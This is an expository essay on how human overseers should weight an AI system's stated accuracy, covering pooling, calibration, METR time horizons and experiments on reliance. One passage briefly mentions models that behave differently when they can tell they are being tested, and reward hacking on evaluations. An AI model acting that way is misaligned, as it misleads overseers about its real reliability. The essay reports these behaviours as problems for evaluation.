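A weight of 20 corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, and a weight of 500 to 1.3 points. A figure from 10,000 test scans may therefore still warrant a weight of only 20. The size of the test set also limits the weight, so a figure from 60 scans can't have a weight above about 60. Separate results for each site, which FDA's draft guidance recommends, would let a hospital estimate $\sigma$ instead of guessing it.

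### When a bad run means that conditions have changed

If the software is still 90% accurate, the chance that it gets 11 or fewer of 20 scans right is about 6 in 100,000. Across 50 separate batches of 20, the chance of seeing at least one this bad is 0.3%. An overseer who keeps the weight of 500 and settles on 88.7% is in effect treating the run as bad luck. With a weight of 20, which allows for much more variation, the chance of a run this poor is still only about 1 in 190.

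It makes more sense to assign an explicit probability to a change in conditions. Suppose the radiologist had put that probability at 1%, and thought that after a change any accuracy from 0 to 100% was equally likely. A result of exactly 11 out of 20 is about 900 times more likely under that assumption than under a steady 90% accuracy, so it raises her probability of a change from 1% to 90%. If conditions have changed, she estimates the new accuracy at 55%, because the old figure no longer counts.

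Before she concludes this, she should check how the 20 scans came to her attention. If the software flagged all 20, 11 right would be a good result, because at the 5% prevalence in the earlier example, a 90% accurate program gets only 6 or 7 flags in 20 right. If she and the software disagreed on all 20, and she is right 70% of the time, the simple formula for disagreements gives a chance of about 1 in 80 that the software would do this badly. That is still unlikely, but about 200 times more likely than 6 in 100,000.

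Records of deployed systems often have this problem. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, point out that the interactions people grade are often those that drew a complaint, a flag or a reviewer's attention. They illustrated the resulting bias with PRISM, a dataset in which users rated every response they got from language models. When they sampled rejected responses at about twice the rate of the others, the bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. An overseer can avoid this by following up a random sample of cases, including ones where she and the AI agreed.

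If the 20 scans are a fair sample, the next step is to find out how her clinic differs from the test, because the remedy depends on the cause.

The cases an overseer faces may differ from those used to measure the stated rate. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) argue in *To Err Is AI!* that accuracy on a fixed test set can't faithfully represent a system's trustworthiness on unfamiliar data. The gap can be large for general-purpose models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that top its index of benchmark performance. When cases differ in this way, a vendor's figure deserves little weight, however many test cases it is based on.

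The model may also have changed since the test, and an update can make a stated rate too low as well as too high. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an example from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, was estimated to succeed at the same rate on tasks that take about 12 hours. After an update, an overseer can keep the old record but give it less weight. If the radiologist's 29 right and 11 wrong come from the previous version, halving both counts leaves the estimate at 72.5%, but the next 20 scans will count as much as everything before them.

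A change in prevalence is easier to correct for. A program with 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity is 90% accurate when a fifth of the scans show a bleed, and 82.5% accurate when half do. If sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same, the overseer can recalculate the accuracy and predictive values from the new prevalence without waiting for new results.

Sometimes the stated rate is still correct, but the errors fall on the cases where they do the most harm. Suppose a mistake does 50 units of harm in 50 of 1,000 cases and 1 unit in the rest. If an AI with 90% accuracy spreads its 100 errors evenly across all cases, they do 345 units of harm. If it gets half of the 50 high-stakes cases wrong, its 100 errors do 1,325 units. Its accuracy is 90% either way, so the overseer needs a separate rate for the high-stakes cases.

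A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently in ordinary use. Adding test cases doesn't solve this, because they only give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves when tested. The overseer's own record of the model's performance is better evidence, provided the model can't tell which outputs somebody will check. A model can also earn points on a test without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, human reviewers check suspicious test runs for this and correct the scores.

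### What a finer breakdown is worth

Suppose the software is right on 98% of adults' scans, which make up 80% of the total, and on 58% of children's. The overall rate is $0.8\times98\%+0.2\times58\%=90\%$. A radiologist who is right 75% of the time on both groups reaches 90% by always accepting the software's answer. If she knows the software's rate for each group, she can decide the children's scans herself and reach $0.8\times98\%+0.2\times75\%=93.4\%$.

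The gain depends on her own accuracy, which the table assumes is the same for adults and children. The table also assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and that she either accepts the model's answers for a whole group or takes over that group.

| Overseer's accuracy | Best result knowing only the overall 90% | Best result knowing both rates | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 90% | 90% | 0 |
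| 75% | 90% | 93.4% | 3.4 |
| 90% | 90% | 96.4% | 6.4 |
| 95% | 95% | 97.4% | 2.4 |
| 99% | 99% | 99% | 0 |

The gain is largest when the overseer and the AI are equally accurate overall. An overseer with 95% accuracy, who would otherwise decide everything herself, can use the finer rates to identify the cases she should leave to the AI. An overseer with 55% or 99% accuracy gains nothing, because she is either worse than the AI in both groups or better in both. Splitting the AI's 90% rate into 92% for adults and 82% for children would not help the radiologist who is right 75% of the time, because the AI is more accurate than she is in both groups.

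She also needs her own rate for each group. If children's scans are hard for her too and she gets only 55% of them right, taking them over would lower the accuracy of the final decisions to 89.4%.

### Small samples and partial pooling

Each split leaves fewer test cases in each group. Suppose the vendor tested 60 scans, and the software was right on 47 of 48 adults and 7 of 12 children, which gives the 98% and 58% in the example. The standard error of a rate $p$ from $n$ cases is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 14 percentage points for the children's rate. The software's true accuracy on children could easily be above the radiologist's 75%. If it were 80%, the software would get 7 or fewer of 12 right about 7% of the time.

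The risk grows with the number of groups. If a vendor reports ten groups of 12 scans, and the software is 80% accurate in all of them, there is a 53% chance that at least one group will show 58% or less. An overseer who takes over the worst-looking group will often be reacting to chance.

Partial pooling moves each group's rate towards the overall rate, and moves it further when the group has fewer cases. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) does this with the same beta distribution as before, using the domain's expected rate in place of the vendor's figure and each subdomain's counts in place of the local cases. The weight $s$ now depends on how much the groups tend to differ.

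If groups typically differ from 90% by about 10 points, $s$ is 8 and the pooled estimate for children is $(7.2+7)/20=71\%$, so the radiologist should take over these scans. If groups typically differ by only 6.5 points, $s$ is 20, the estimate is 78%, and she should accept the software's answers. With only twelve cases, she needs to know something about the other groups to decide. If the software had been right on 70 of 120 children, the estimates would be 60% and 63%, and she should take over either way.

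Kawano and colleagues use a more general version, which also works for grades on a scale. The weight on a group's own rate is

$$\gamma=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+d}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance between groups and $d$ is the squared standard error of the group's own rate. They warn that the normal approximation behind this formula is weakest in the smallest groups. The children's scans show how much that can matter. With a 10-point spread between groups and the 14-point standard error, $\gamma$ is 33% and the estimate is 79%, compared with 71% from the counts. For yes-or-no outcomes in small groups, it is safer to work from the counts.

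They tested several versions on 9,324 benchmark questions of 34 types, for which they had all the answers from Microsoft's phi-4 model. With a 10% sample, about 27 questions per type, estimating each type's accuracy from its own questions gave a typical error of 8.2 points. Pooling towards a common average barely reduced this error. It fell to 5.9 points when they also used the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly, and pooled most strongly among types from the same benchmark. Partial pooling therefore helps most when there is independent evidence of which groups are hard. The radiologist might use an earlier version's record on children's scans as that evidence.

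Pooling is least reliable for unusual groups, which are the ones an overseer most needs to know about. *Calibrating hierarchical Bayesian domain inference for a proportion* (2025) notes that the intervals from such models contain the true rate as often as they should on average across groups, but not necessarily within each group. If the software is right on only 58% of children's scans, a pooled estimate of 78% will look more stable than the raw figure but be further from the truth. According to *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), too much pooling biases an estimate and too little leaves it unstable.

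### Choosing a grouping when a case belongs to several

Suppose the next scan shows a child who has just had brain surgery, and the software is right on 70% of post-surgery scans. The ideal figure would be its accuracy on children after surgery, but a test set of 60 scans may contain only one or two scans of such children.

For a child who has had surgery, a common shortcut is to apply both penalties. The odds of a correct output are 9 overall, 1.38 for children and 2.33 after surgery, so the shortcut multiplies the overall odds by 0.15 for age and by 0.26 for surgery. This gives odds of 0.36, or 26% accuracy. The shortcut is reasonable if age and surgery cause separate difficulties. If the software does badly on children mainly because many of the children in the test had had surgery, the calculation counts one difficulty twice. A statistical model can estimate both effects together, but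 only if the test includes enough adults who have had surgery and enough children who have not.

Nested groups are simpler, as when scans after surgery might divide into those after tumour removal and those after a shunt operation. Kawano and colleagues add one effect for each level of nesting and estimate from the data how much the groups differ at that level. If the finer division makes no difference to accuracy, its effects shrink towards zero and the estimate moves towards the broader group's.

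The overseer must be able to tell which group a case belongs to before she decides whether to override the model. Most errors may occur on scans with a subtle bleed, for example, but she can't assign a scan to that group without already knowing the answer. Whoever chooses the groups should also do so before looking at the results, or check them on cases that weren't used to choose them. Otherwise they will tend to pick groups on which the model did badly by chance.

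No grouping is best in general. Kawano and colleagues grouped the responses in the PRISM data in a hierarchy, by language model and type of conversation. It improved the estimates when the only other information was an AI judge's score, but made them worse once they added details such as response length. They chose between methods by repeatedly leaving out part of the graded sample and predicting it from the rest. In the sample they describe in detail, this test ranked all seven methods in the same order as their true errors.

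### Task length and METR's time horizons

For AI agents that write software, the length of the task is a useful grouping. METR measures length by how long skilled people take, then fits a curve for each model:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

Here $p$ is the probability of success and $t$ is the time the task takes a human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which $p$ is one half. The horizon was around 110 minutes for frontier models such as o3, and had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models were quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that this progress was becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon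 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set.

Two time horizons are enough to estimate a model's success rate at other task lengths, but one is not. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's horizons for GPT-5, a model from 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. A curve through these points gives a success rate of about 94% on five-minute tasks and 26% on eight-hour tasks. On a test with equal numbers of each, GPT-5 would score about 60%, which is far too low for the five-minute tasks and far too high for the eight-hour tasks.

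The curve also pools data, because it uses tasks of every length to estimate the rate at each length, and this can hide real differences. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly changes as task length rises from 2 to 30 minutes. GPT-5's true rate on five-minute tasks is therefore probably closer to its 80% at 25 minutes than the simple curve suggests. An overseer gains little from knowing whether a task takes 5 minutes or 20, but a lot from knowing whether it takes 30 minutes or 5 hours.

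Estimates for long tasks also suffer from small samples. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, and explains that METR's tests then contained few very long tasks. The task lengths are uncertain too. METR (2026) suggests that correcting for noise in the human times could reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. In a reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a plausible systematic error in the human times moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The trend is therefore much more reliable than the success rate an overseer would read off the curve for a particular ten-hour task.

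The kind of task matters as well as its length. Newsroom America describes two tasks in METR's November update that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The gap between tests and ordinary work may be larger still. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. These are a commentator's calculations across quite different kinds of task, so the exact multiples deserve little weight.

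When a model has a 50% success rate on software tasks of the same length, its chance of success usually still varies from task to task. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across models. If only length mattered, all of a model's runs on a task should have had the same outcome about 60% of the time, but the actual figure was 83%.

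One checked result on a task is therefore strong evidence about the next attempt at it. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results, a single success raises the chance that it will succeed again from 50% to 83%. But ten successes on one task are much weaker evidence about other two-hour tasks than one success on each of ten different tasks. An overseer who counts every run as a separate case in the beta formula will be far too confident in the result.

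### Combining a domain rate with item-level confidence

An overseer would like to know which third a task belongs to before anyone checks the result. A confidence attached to each output could provide this, and might make the domain rate redundant, provided it is calibrated within each domain. For example, if the software is right on 80% of the scans it rates at 80%, both for adults and for children, then knowing the patient's age adds nothing to the score.

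Even when the software's scores are calibrated over all scans together, a radiologist may need to know the domain as well as the score to decide whether to override it. Suppose that half of the scans rated at 80% are children's, and that the software is right on 95% of the adults' and 65% of the children's. The average is 80%, so the scores look perfectly calibrated. But a radiologist who is right 75% of the time should accept the software's answer for an adult and use her own for a child.

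Checking calibration within a domain takes even more data than estimating its accuracy. The 12 children's scans in the test set are too few to check whether the software is calibrated at 60%, 80% and 95% confidence separately. It is more realistic to estimate a single correction for each domain, partially pooled with the corrections for other domains. The domain's accuracy rate is still useful for decisions made before there is any output, such as whether to run the software on children's scans.

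Using both the software's confidence score and its accuracy rate for a group of patients can count the same evidence twice. Suppose the software already lowers its confidence on children's scans, so that its scores are calibrated for children. It gives a confidence of 90% on one child's scan. The radiologist remembers that the software is right on only 58% of children's scans and multiplies the odds by 0.15, as before. She gets 58%, so she decides the case herself. She is right on 75% of such cases, while the software would have been right on 90%.

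The same multiplication is correct if the software's scores don't account for age, that is, if right answers have the same spread of scores for adults and children, and wrong answers do too. A 90% score is then no better than average, and the output is right only 58% of the time. Most systems probably fall somewhere in between.

A hospital with enough resolved cases can estimate how much of the domain difference the confidence already includes. It fits the model

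$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})}=b_0+b_1\log\frac{q}{1-q}+b_{\text{domain}}$$

where $q$ is the stated confidence and $b_{\text{domain}}$ is the correction for each domain. If $b_1$ is close to 1 and the other terms are close to zero, the overseer can use the confidence as it stands. A strongly negative correction for children means that the scores leave out much of the extra difficulty.

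The hospital can also do a rough check without new diagnoses by comparing the software's average confidence on all its children's scans with the best available estimate of the software's accuracy on them. If the estimate is 58% and the average confidence is about the same, the scores probably already reflect the domain difference, and correcting for it again would be a mistake. If the average confidence is 90%, the scores don't reflect the difference.

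## Experiments that vary the accuracy people are told

Under the override rule, a change in the AI's stated accuracy should affect an overseer's decision only if it crosses the overseer's own accuracy. In a disagreement, an overseer who is right 75% of the time should override an AI that is 60% accurate but defer to one that is 90% accurate, while an overseer who is right 55% of the time should defer to both. Researchers can test how people respond by showing everyone the same AI outputs and varying only the stated accuracy.

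### Predicting the outcomes of speed dates

The founding study of this kind is Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach's *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019). They recruited 1,994 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to predict whether a speed dater would want to see a date again. Participants read about both people, including the dater's ratings of the date, and made a first prediction. They then saw a model's yes-or-no prediction and could change their own.

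Some participants received no accuracy figure. The others read that the model had been right for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the daters in a large data set, and they saw the figure again with every prediction. All of these figures were true, because Yin and colleagues had built four models that scored 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% on 500 other daters but made identical predictions for the forty dates in the experiment. Those predictions were right 80% of the time. Participants learned this only after the first twenty dates, from a screen that also showed their own accuracy.

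The main measure was the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements with the AI in which the person then adopted its answer. Yin and colleagues' paper shows the averages only in charts. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, put them at about 30% for people who saw no accuracy figure, no different for those who saw 60% or 70%, and higher for those who saw 90% or 95%. The significance tests in Yin and colleagues' paper also separated the 90% and 95% groups from the others.

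In the first half, the stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in switch fractions between participants. In the second half, after the feedback, it explained only 1.4%, which was still statistically significant. Half the participants could earn ten cents for each correct answer, but the payment made no significant difference in either half.

The beta formula from the previous section also predicts a smaller effect after feedback. The model had been right on 16 of the first 20 dates. The table shows what each group should then have believed about its accuracy, depending on how many local cases they gave the same weight as the stated figure.

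| Stated accuracy | Estimate if the stated figure is worth 20 cases | Estimate if it is worth 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 61% |
| 70% | 75% | 70% |
| 90% | 85% | 90% |
| 95% | 88% | 94% |

The gap between the groups told 60% and 90% shrinks from 30 points to 15 if the stated figure gets a weight of 20, but hardly shrinks if it gets a weight of 500, the size of the test set. So participants may have given the stated figure a fairly low weight.

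The feedback screen also showed people their own accuracy, which allows another reading. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as the model. A participant who learns that she was right on 11 of 20 dates (55%) should follow the model whether its accuracy is 60% or 95%. The stated figure then stops affecting her decision, even if she believes it.

This second reading also explains why all the groups agreed with the model more often after the feedback, even people who had read that it was 95% accurate and had just seen it score 80%. Yin and colleagues considered three explanations, and the data best fitted the one in which people compare their own accuracy with the model's observed accuracy. For example, 146 people who had read "60%" scored higher than that themselves but lower than the model's 80%. Before the feedback, they had reason to keep their own answers. Afterwards,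 their switch fraction rose by 15 percentage points in the group on flat pay and by 11 points in the group with a bonus. But no group saw the model's accuracy without also seeing their own, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

### When the model does much better or worse than its stated rate

In a second experiment with 757 people, Yin and colleagues chose dates on which the model was right either 55% or 100% of the time. Participants read that its accuracy was 60% or 90%. Before the feedback, the higher figure led to more switching in both versions. After the feedback, it still did among people who had seen the model score 100%, but the stated figure made no significant difference among those who had seen it score 55%.

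A score of 55% on 20 dates is 11 right, the same poor record as the radiologist's software in the previous section, so people who stopped relying on the 90% figure reacted sensibly. A perfect score is just as hard to reconcile with a stated 60%, because a 60% accurate model would get 20 out of 20 only about 4 times in 100,000. People who had read "60%" should therefore also have dropped that figure and followed the model about as much as those who had read "90%", but they didn't. Participants seem to have dropped a high stated accuracy after a poor record more readily than a low one after a perfect record, although comparing one significant result with one non-significant result is weak evidence for this.

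In the third experiment, 1,042 people read that the model was 50% or 90% accurate, saw it score 55%, 80% or 100% on the first twenty dates, and then all received identical predictions for the second twenty. Observed accuracy clearly affected switching at both stated figures, and the stated figure affected switching at every level of observed accuracy, including 55%. Yin and colleagues think they could detect the stated figure's effect this time because the gap between 50% and 90% was wider. The safest conclusion is probably that a poor record greatly weakens the influence of a stated rate but doesn't always remove it.

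The participants were laypeople who spent a few minutes on a low-stakes task and received their feedback as a single summary. A radiologist, by contrast, learns about errors one at a time, often weeks later, and never sees her accuracy displayed beside the software's. Yin and colleagues suggest giving people such a comparison by having them make their own predictions before they use a model. This may be the paper's most useful idea for an overseer, since it provides the $c$ that the override rule needs.

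### Why agreement with the AI should not simply match its accuracy

He and colleagues interpret the speed-dating results as under-reliance. They write that people agreed with the model in about 75% of their final decisions when they saw no accuracy figure, and in only about 80% when its stated accuracy was 90% or 95%. On this view, people should follow a 95% accurate system about 95% of the time.

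Agreement with the model is a poor measure of how people respond to its stated accuracy, because it includes cases where they had the same answer as the model from the start. If people ended up agreeing with the model on 75% of dates and switched to its answer in 30% of their disagreements, they must have agreed with it on about 64% of dates before they saw its prediction. To reach 80% agreement, they would have to switch in about 44% of disagreements. In this example, a five-point rise in agreement corresponds to a rise of about 14 points in switching.

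The larger problem is that an AI's accuracy is the wrong target for how often an overseer agrees with it. An overseer who can't tell right outputs from wrong ones should follow a 90% accurate AI every time, provided she is less accurate than it is and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. One who can spot every error should follow it exactly 90% of the time. Both make the best use of what they know, but only the second matches the AI's accuracy. Matching doesn't guarantee a good result either. On yes-or-no questions, an overseer who follows this AI 90% of the time could get anywhere from 80% to 100% of decisions right, depending on which outputs she overrides.

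If an AI described as "90% accurate" really is right on 90% of a person's cases, and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, then by the earlier arithmetic she can at best match it by following it only 80% of the time. The complaint about under-reliance is then fair, or at least she has gained nothing from her effort. But the model in the speed-dating experiment was right on 80% of the dates, whatever accuracy the participants had read. A participant who followed it 80% of the time could have had any final accuracy from 60% to 100%.

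When some errors are worse than others, an overseer may be right to override a model even if this makes the final decisions less accurate. Suppose the 90% accurate software reads the same 1,000 scans as before, and a missed bleed is again 50 times as bad as a false alarm. The radiologist catches 95% of bleeds but also suspects a bleed on 22% of clear scans, and her errors are independent of the software's given the true condition. Her best policy is to accept every flag and override the software whenever it calls a scan clear but she suspects a bleed.

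She will then override 193 outputs and follow the software 81% of the time. Only 5 of those overrides will correct an error, and the accuracy of the final decisions will fall from 90% to 72%. Anyone who judged her by agreement or accuracy would tell her to stop overriding, but the total harm, measured in false alarms, will fall from 345 to 296 because she will catch nearly all the bleeds that the software missed.

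Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) object more generally to this kind of verdict. They argue that researchers can blame poor decisions on bias only if participants had the information a rational agent would need to find the best decision. In the first half of the speed-dating experiment, participants didn't know their own accuracy, so they couldn't have worked out how often to switch. The experiment clearly shows that the stated figure changes behaviour, but the switch fractions alone can't show whether the change was too large or too small.

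### A stated 50% and an explained 75%

One result from the hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed is hard to defend on any reading of the rule. The experiment, reported by Lai and Tan (2019) in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, used a data set in which half of the reviews were fake, and a simple classifier that could identify them with 87% accuracy. In each version of the task, 80 participants judged 20 reviews each.

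People were right 51% of the time without help, which is no better than guessing. Those who saw the classifier's answer reached 62%, and those who also read that it was about 87% accurate reached 75%. Accepting every answer would have given them 87%, so even the last group overrode the classifier far too often.

Lai and Tan then told other groups that the same classifier was 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. Acceptance fell as the figure fell, but only slightly. People told "50%" still accepted more of its answers than people who had seen no figure. When half the reviews are fake, a classifier with 50% accuracy is no better than guessing, so its answers should have no influence.

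The effect disappeared when Lai and Tan added that 50% accuracy meant the classifier was correct 5 out of 10 times. Acceptance dropped by about 10% and was then statistically indistinguishable from acceptance with no figure. This suggests that some people had taken the bare percentage as a sign of quality without thinking about what it meant. Consistent with this, people also accepted more answers when they were shown reviews with random words highlighted, perhaps because any extra detail made the classifier look more credible.

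The people judging speed daters showed no such boost from a stated 60%. The wording may be the reason, since Yin and colleagues explained in the instructions that the model's predictions were correct for that percentage of daters. Lai and Tan tested their "out of 10" wording only for 50% and 60%, where it reduced acceptance, so their results don't show whether it would also help people accept more answers from an AI accurate enough to deserve it.

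He and colleagues tested a different way of explaining the number. They asked 281 people to approve or reject loan applications, first alone and then with a system's advice. One group saw only the advice, and another also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third group read this along with a comparison, such as that the system was right about as often as a five-day weather forecast or about as often as French trains are on time.

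Neither the figure nor the comparisons significantly changed how often people followed the system. People's final decisions were right 54% of the time with the advice alone, 55% with the figure and 48% with a comparison. The system was right on seven of the ten cases, so accepting all its advice would have made them right 70% of the time. A second study showed 248 people three different comparisons each and found no difference between the comparisons in how much people relied on the system.

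He and colleagues think the participants understood the figure well enough but overestimated their own skill. This is plausible, although the researchers didn't measure understanding objectively. Some participants complained that they knew nothing about French trains, and one distrusted the system because they distrusted weather forecasts. Comparing a system to something people distrust may make them trust it less than its accuracy warrants.

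Finding no effect from the plain 75% figure is consistent with the speed-dating study, where stated accuracies of 60% and 70% also made little difference. The sample was also too small to rule out a modest effect, because He and colleagues planned it to detect an effect about as large as the one Yin and colleagues found across their whole range, from no figure to 95%.

### Disclosing a rate for a human or an algorithm

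People may respond differently to the same accuracy rate if the adviser is a human rather than an algorithm. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) had 410 people estimate the value of a house. Participants then saw a valuation from either an estate agent or an algorithm, always 6% below their own, and gave a final estimate. Some also read that 90% of the adviser's valuations were within $5,000 of the sale price.

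The outcome was the weight of advice, which is how far people moved from their own estimate toward the adviser's, as a share of the distance between the two. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice and 1 means they adopted it fully. Among people deciding whether to sell the house, the 90% figure raised the average weight from 0.55 to 0.66, with no significant difference between the two advisers. Among people reporting the value on a loan application, where somebody else would check it, the figure raised the weight of the agent's advice from 0.58 to 0.79, but the weight of the algorithm's advice stayed about the same (0.72 without the figure and 0.70 with it).

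Aghazadeh and colleagues suggest that people who expect scrutiny pay more attention to the 10% of cases where the algorithm fails, and forgive a human adviser more easily. The figure may also have added little because the algorithm already seemed objective enough for a loan application. The evidence for a difference between the advisers is not strong. The relevant interaction has a p-value of 0.02 in a one-tailed test, or about 0.05 in the more usual two-tailed test.

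All of these weights are lower than the theory recommends. On a $300,000 house, a gap of 6% is $18,000. If a homeowner's own estimates are typically off by that much and 90% of the adviser's valuations fall within $5,000 of the sale price, she should give the advice a weight of about 0.97, assuming that the two sets of errors are independent and normally distributed. Participants may not have believed that anyone could value houses so precisely. A pilot study also suggests this, since a stated accuracy of 99% had no more effect than one of 90%.

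In these experiments, disclosing a high rate mostly increased reliance, but it can also reduce it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes two studies by Kim and Song, from 2020 and 2023, in which people were less likely to accept an AI's recommendations after reading that it was 80% accurate than when they were told nothing about its performance. This is reasonable if they had assumed that it was nearly always right. People adjust their expectations up or down when they read a figure, so an experiment that compares "80%" with no figure partly measures what its participants expected of AI at the time. Those expectations have probably changed a good deal since 2019. But a low starting expectation would justify the result for the stated 50% on hotel reviews only if people had expected the classifier to do worse than chance.

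The link between information and belief can also be weak. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants saw photographs and estimated the probability that each person was over 21, with recommendations from an AI. A treatment labelled "NOINFO" made no significant difference to the weight they gave the AI, but their beliefs about its accuracy did predict that weight. Participants who believed the AI was 20 percentage points more accurate gave it about 0.07 more weight, on a scale from 0 to 1, and those who were 20 points more confident in their own estimates gave it about 0.06 less. These are correlations, and people who had followed the AI a lot may have judged it more accurate afterwards.

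### "20% wrong" and "80% right"

A developer can describe the same record as an accuracy rate or as an error rate. Vicente and Matute tested both on 175 students, who pretended to be clinicians and classified images of tissue by whether they had more dark or light cells. An AI recommendation appeared with each of the first 60 images. One group had read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third nothing about accuracy.

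The AI was wrong on 10 of the 60 images, all with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells. On these images, participants in the "20% wrong" group made errors 13% of the time, compared with 20% in the "80% correct" group and 29% in the group given no accuracy figure. On the other images, where the AI was right, the three groups did about equally well. Telling people the AI was "20% wrong" therefore reduced over-reliance without visibly increasing under-reliance.

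Vicente and Matute conclude that designers should emphasise the risk of error rather than the accuracy. Their data support giving people some information about errors, but don't clearly favour either wording. In the second half of the AI-assisted images, the "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors than the group without a figure, but the "80% correct" group did not. The two groups given a figure didn't differ significantly from each other. The averages and spreads in the paper give a 95% confidence interval for the 7-point gap between them that runs from about 5 points in favour of "80% correct" to 19 points in favour of "20% wrong".

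Earlier evidence is also mixed. Vicente and Matute cite a 2005 experiment by Lacson and colleagues in which the wording changed how people used an automated aid. Kim and Song, however, found no difference between stating a 20% error rate and stating 80% accuracy.

A warning may reduce errors even if it gives no accuracy rate. In a second experiment with 198 people, half read only that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. They made errors on 15% to 19% of the images that the AI got wrong, depending on the type of mistake, compared with 24% to 35% for those who had not read the warning. In a third experiment, the warning again reduced errors somewhat, but people with the AI still made more errors than people who worked alone.

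That last result shows that a warning worked so well here because the task was easy. Participants made errors on only about 6% of the images that were equally close to an even split but where the AI was right, while the AI was wrong on 17% of all images. Under the override rule, people in this position should keep their own answer whenever they disagree with the AI, so any message that made them do so was bound to help. On hotel reviews, by contrast, people could do no better than guess, and a warning that led them to override the classifier more often would have lowered their accuracy.

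The overall rate also did not show that this AI failed on every image of one kind and on no others. This was the most useful fact about the AI, because a participant who knew it would not have needed a warning about the other images.

### Whether people discount a stated 90%

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed to describe choices under risk, offers another explanation for weak responses to high figures. According to the theory, people choose as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. A common form of the weighting curve is

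$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $w(p)$ is the weight it receives in a decision. If $\gamma$ is 1, the two are equal. Experiments usually find a value below 1, and Tversky and Kahneman's own estimate for gains, in 1992, was 0.61. Take a milder value of 0.75 as an illustration. On this curve, a stated 90% carries about as much weight as 81% should, a stated 95% as much as 88%, and a stated 60% as much as 54%.

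Researchers estimate the curve from choices between gambles, often hypothetical ones, so it doesn't show that overseers who are told "90%" believe "81%". People choosing between gambles have no AI to consult, no case to judge and no opinion of their own to defend. A decision weight also differs from a belief, since someone can be certain that a gamble pays off 90% of the time and still choose as if it were 81% because she dislikes the remaining risk.

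The curve may not change the decision to override. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the overseer only has to compare her own chance of being right with the AI's. If she applies the same curve to both, the larger one stays larger, and she makes the same choice she would have made without it. The curve can change her choice only if she applies it to the AI's stated rate but not to her own sense of being right. She might do this, since the AI's rate is a printed number and her own confidence is a feeling, but experiments with gambles can't test whether she does.

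The curve discounts a probability of 90% only mildly, but it could matter a lot when one kind of error is much worse than the other, mainly because it gives small probabilities too much weight. In the earlier example, the risk of a bleed after an all-clear from the software is 0.6%, but on this curve it would carry a weight of about 2%. If a missed bleed is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, that is just enough to make the radiologist override an ordinary all-clear she would otherwise accept, before she has seen anything suspicious on the scan.

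The curve also doesn't explain the benefit of the "20% wrong" wording. It gives a stated accuracy of 80% a weight of 71%, and a stated error rate of 20% a weight of 25%, which leaves 75% for the chance that the AI is right. Weighting alone would therefore make people trust the AI slightly more after reading its error rate. Any advantage of that wording more likely comes from drawing attention to possible mistakes.

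If people discount high figures, a designer could compensate by inflating them. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) proposes this for the probabilities attached to individual outputs. If people treat a reported 90% as 80%, the system would report a true 80% as 90%. (The curve with $\gamma=0.75$ gives almost the same correction, 89%.) Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* describes an experiment in which exaggerating an AI's confidence improved people's answers on tasks where the AI outperformed them and they had been underusing its advice.

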